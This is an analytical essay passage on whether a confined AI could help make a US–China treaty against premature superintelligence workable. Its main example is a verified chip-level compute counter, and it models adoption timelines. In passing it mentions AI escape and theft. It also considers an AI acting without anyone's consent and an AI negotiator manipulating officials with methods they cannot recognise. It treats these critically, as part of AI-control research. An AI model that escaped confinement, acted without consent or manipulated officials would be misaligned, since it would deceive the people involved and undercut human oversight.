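A confined AI would be better used to produce more artifacts like this. Verified login software, verified isolation for AI agents and a verified system for storing models would each need only a few people's consent at any one company. Together they might make theft much harder. Whether they could be decisive depends mainly on how much of the risk comes from theft and escape, and on whether one careless company could undo the benefit.

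### A verified chip mechanism for an international agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at MIRI's Technical Governance Team, propose an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI too early. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and restricts dangerous research, while keeping today's safe uses of AI available. The parties don't trust one another, so they need ways to verify that everyone is complying.

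A confined AI might contribute a mechanism for AI chips that counts how much computing each chip does for training and signs the total for inspectors. The AI would also supply a proof that the mechanism never signs a total that is too low. The mechanism would resemble the provably compliant hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose, but be simpler. It couldn't detect research done on paper or on ordinary computers, so it would support only part of the agreement.

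Unlike the library, such a mechanism could be part of something decisive. Arbital rates a world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies as a borderline case. A treaty between rival states is weaker than that, but if it held long enough, it could give researchers extra years.

The difficulty here is adoption, because the mechanism has no effect until governments require it, chip companies build it in and somebody accounts for the chips that lack it. Negotiating these steps has all the features of open-ended action. Even the specification is political, because the states must agree on what counts as training and where to set the limit.

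Von Hippel gives two reasons to doubt that a multilateral pause would work. A pause can't stop people from misusing AI models that are already free to download, some small enough to run on a phone. States would also be tempted to continue in secret, for fear that their rivals were doing the same. A trustworthy counter on every chip would reduce the problem of secret development, at least for the chips that inspectors know about, but it would do almost nothing about the misuse of models already available.

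Whether people could manage it in time depends on which steps are slow. Suppose the design and proof take 18 months and the negotiations take 30, and the two can run side by side. Once both are complete, chip companies need 12 months to start production, and the states need another 24 to replace or lock away the old chips. These figures are invented, and a real negotiation could take far longer. The whole process takes

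30 + 12 + 24 = 66 months.

A confined AI that finished the design and proof instantly would save no time, because the negotiations happen at the same time and take longer. If the negotiators refused to begin until they saw a working design, the whole process would take 84 months without the AI, and the AI would save 18 of them.

If an AI also ran the negotiations and finished them in 6 months, the total would fall to 42 months. If dangerous AI is 72 months away, people can succeed without such help, and premise 4 is false. If it is 36 months away, the AI negotiator fails too, because factories and old chips take too long, so releasing it gains nothing. Open-ended AI action makes the difference only if the danger arrives between 42 and 66 months from now. The argument against confinement is strongest in that window, which is narrower than "people are too slow" suggests.

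Yudkowsky would object that a powerful enough AI wouldn't wait for treaties or factories. In his example, tiny machines track down GPUs wherever they are. That would avoid the delay by acting without anyone's consent, so it isn't a way of getting the mechanism adopted.

An AI negotiator might also undermine the agreement it was trying to reach. A treaty like this lasts only while each government believes it agreed for good reasons. If Chinese officials later learned that an American AI had talked them into it with methods they couldn't recognise at the time, they would have good reason to suspect the terms and the chips. American officials would react the same way to a Chinese AI. Each side could use its own AI adviser, but then neither would know how much its own negotiators were still deciding.

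Ammann notes that different parties can audit safety guarantees independently, which helps them coordinate even when they don't trust one another. China and the United States could each write their own small checker, run it on the same proof and get the same answer, without trusting the AI that found the proof or the country that owns it. Each would still have to examine physical chips to check that they matched the design.
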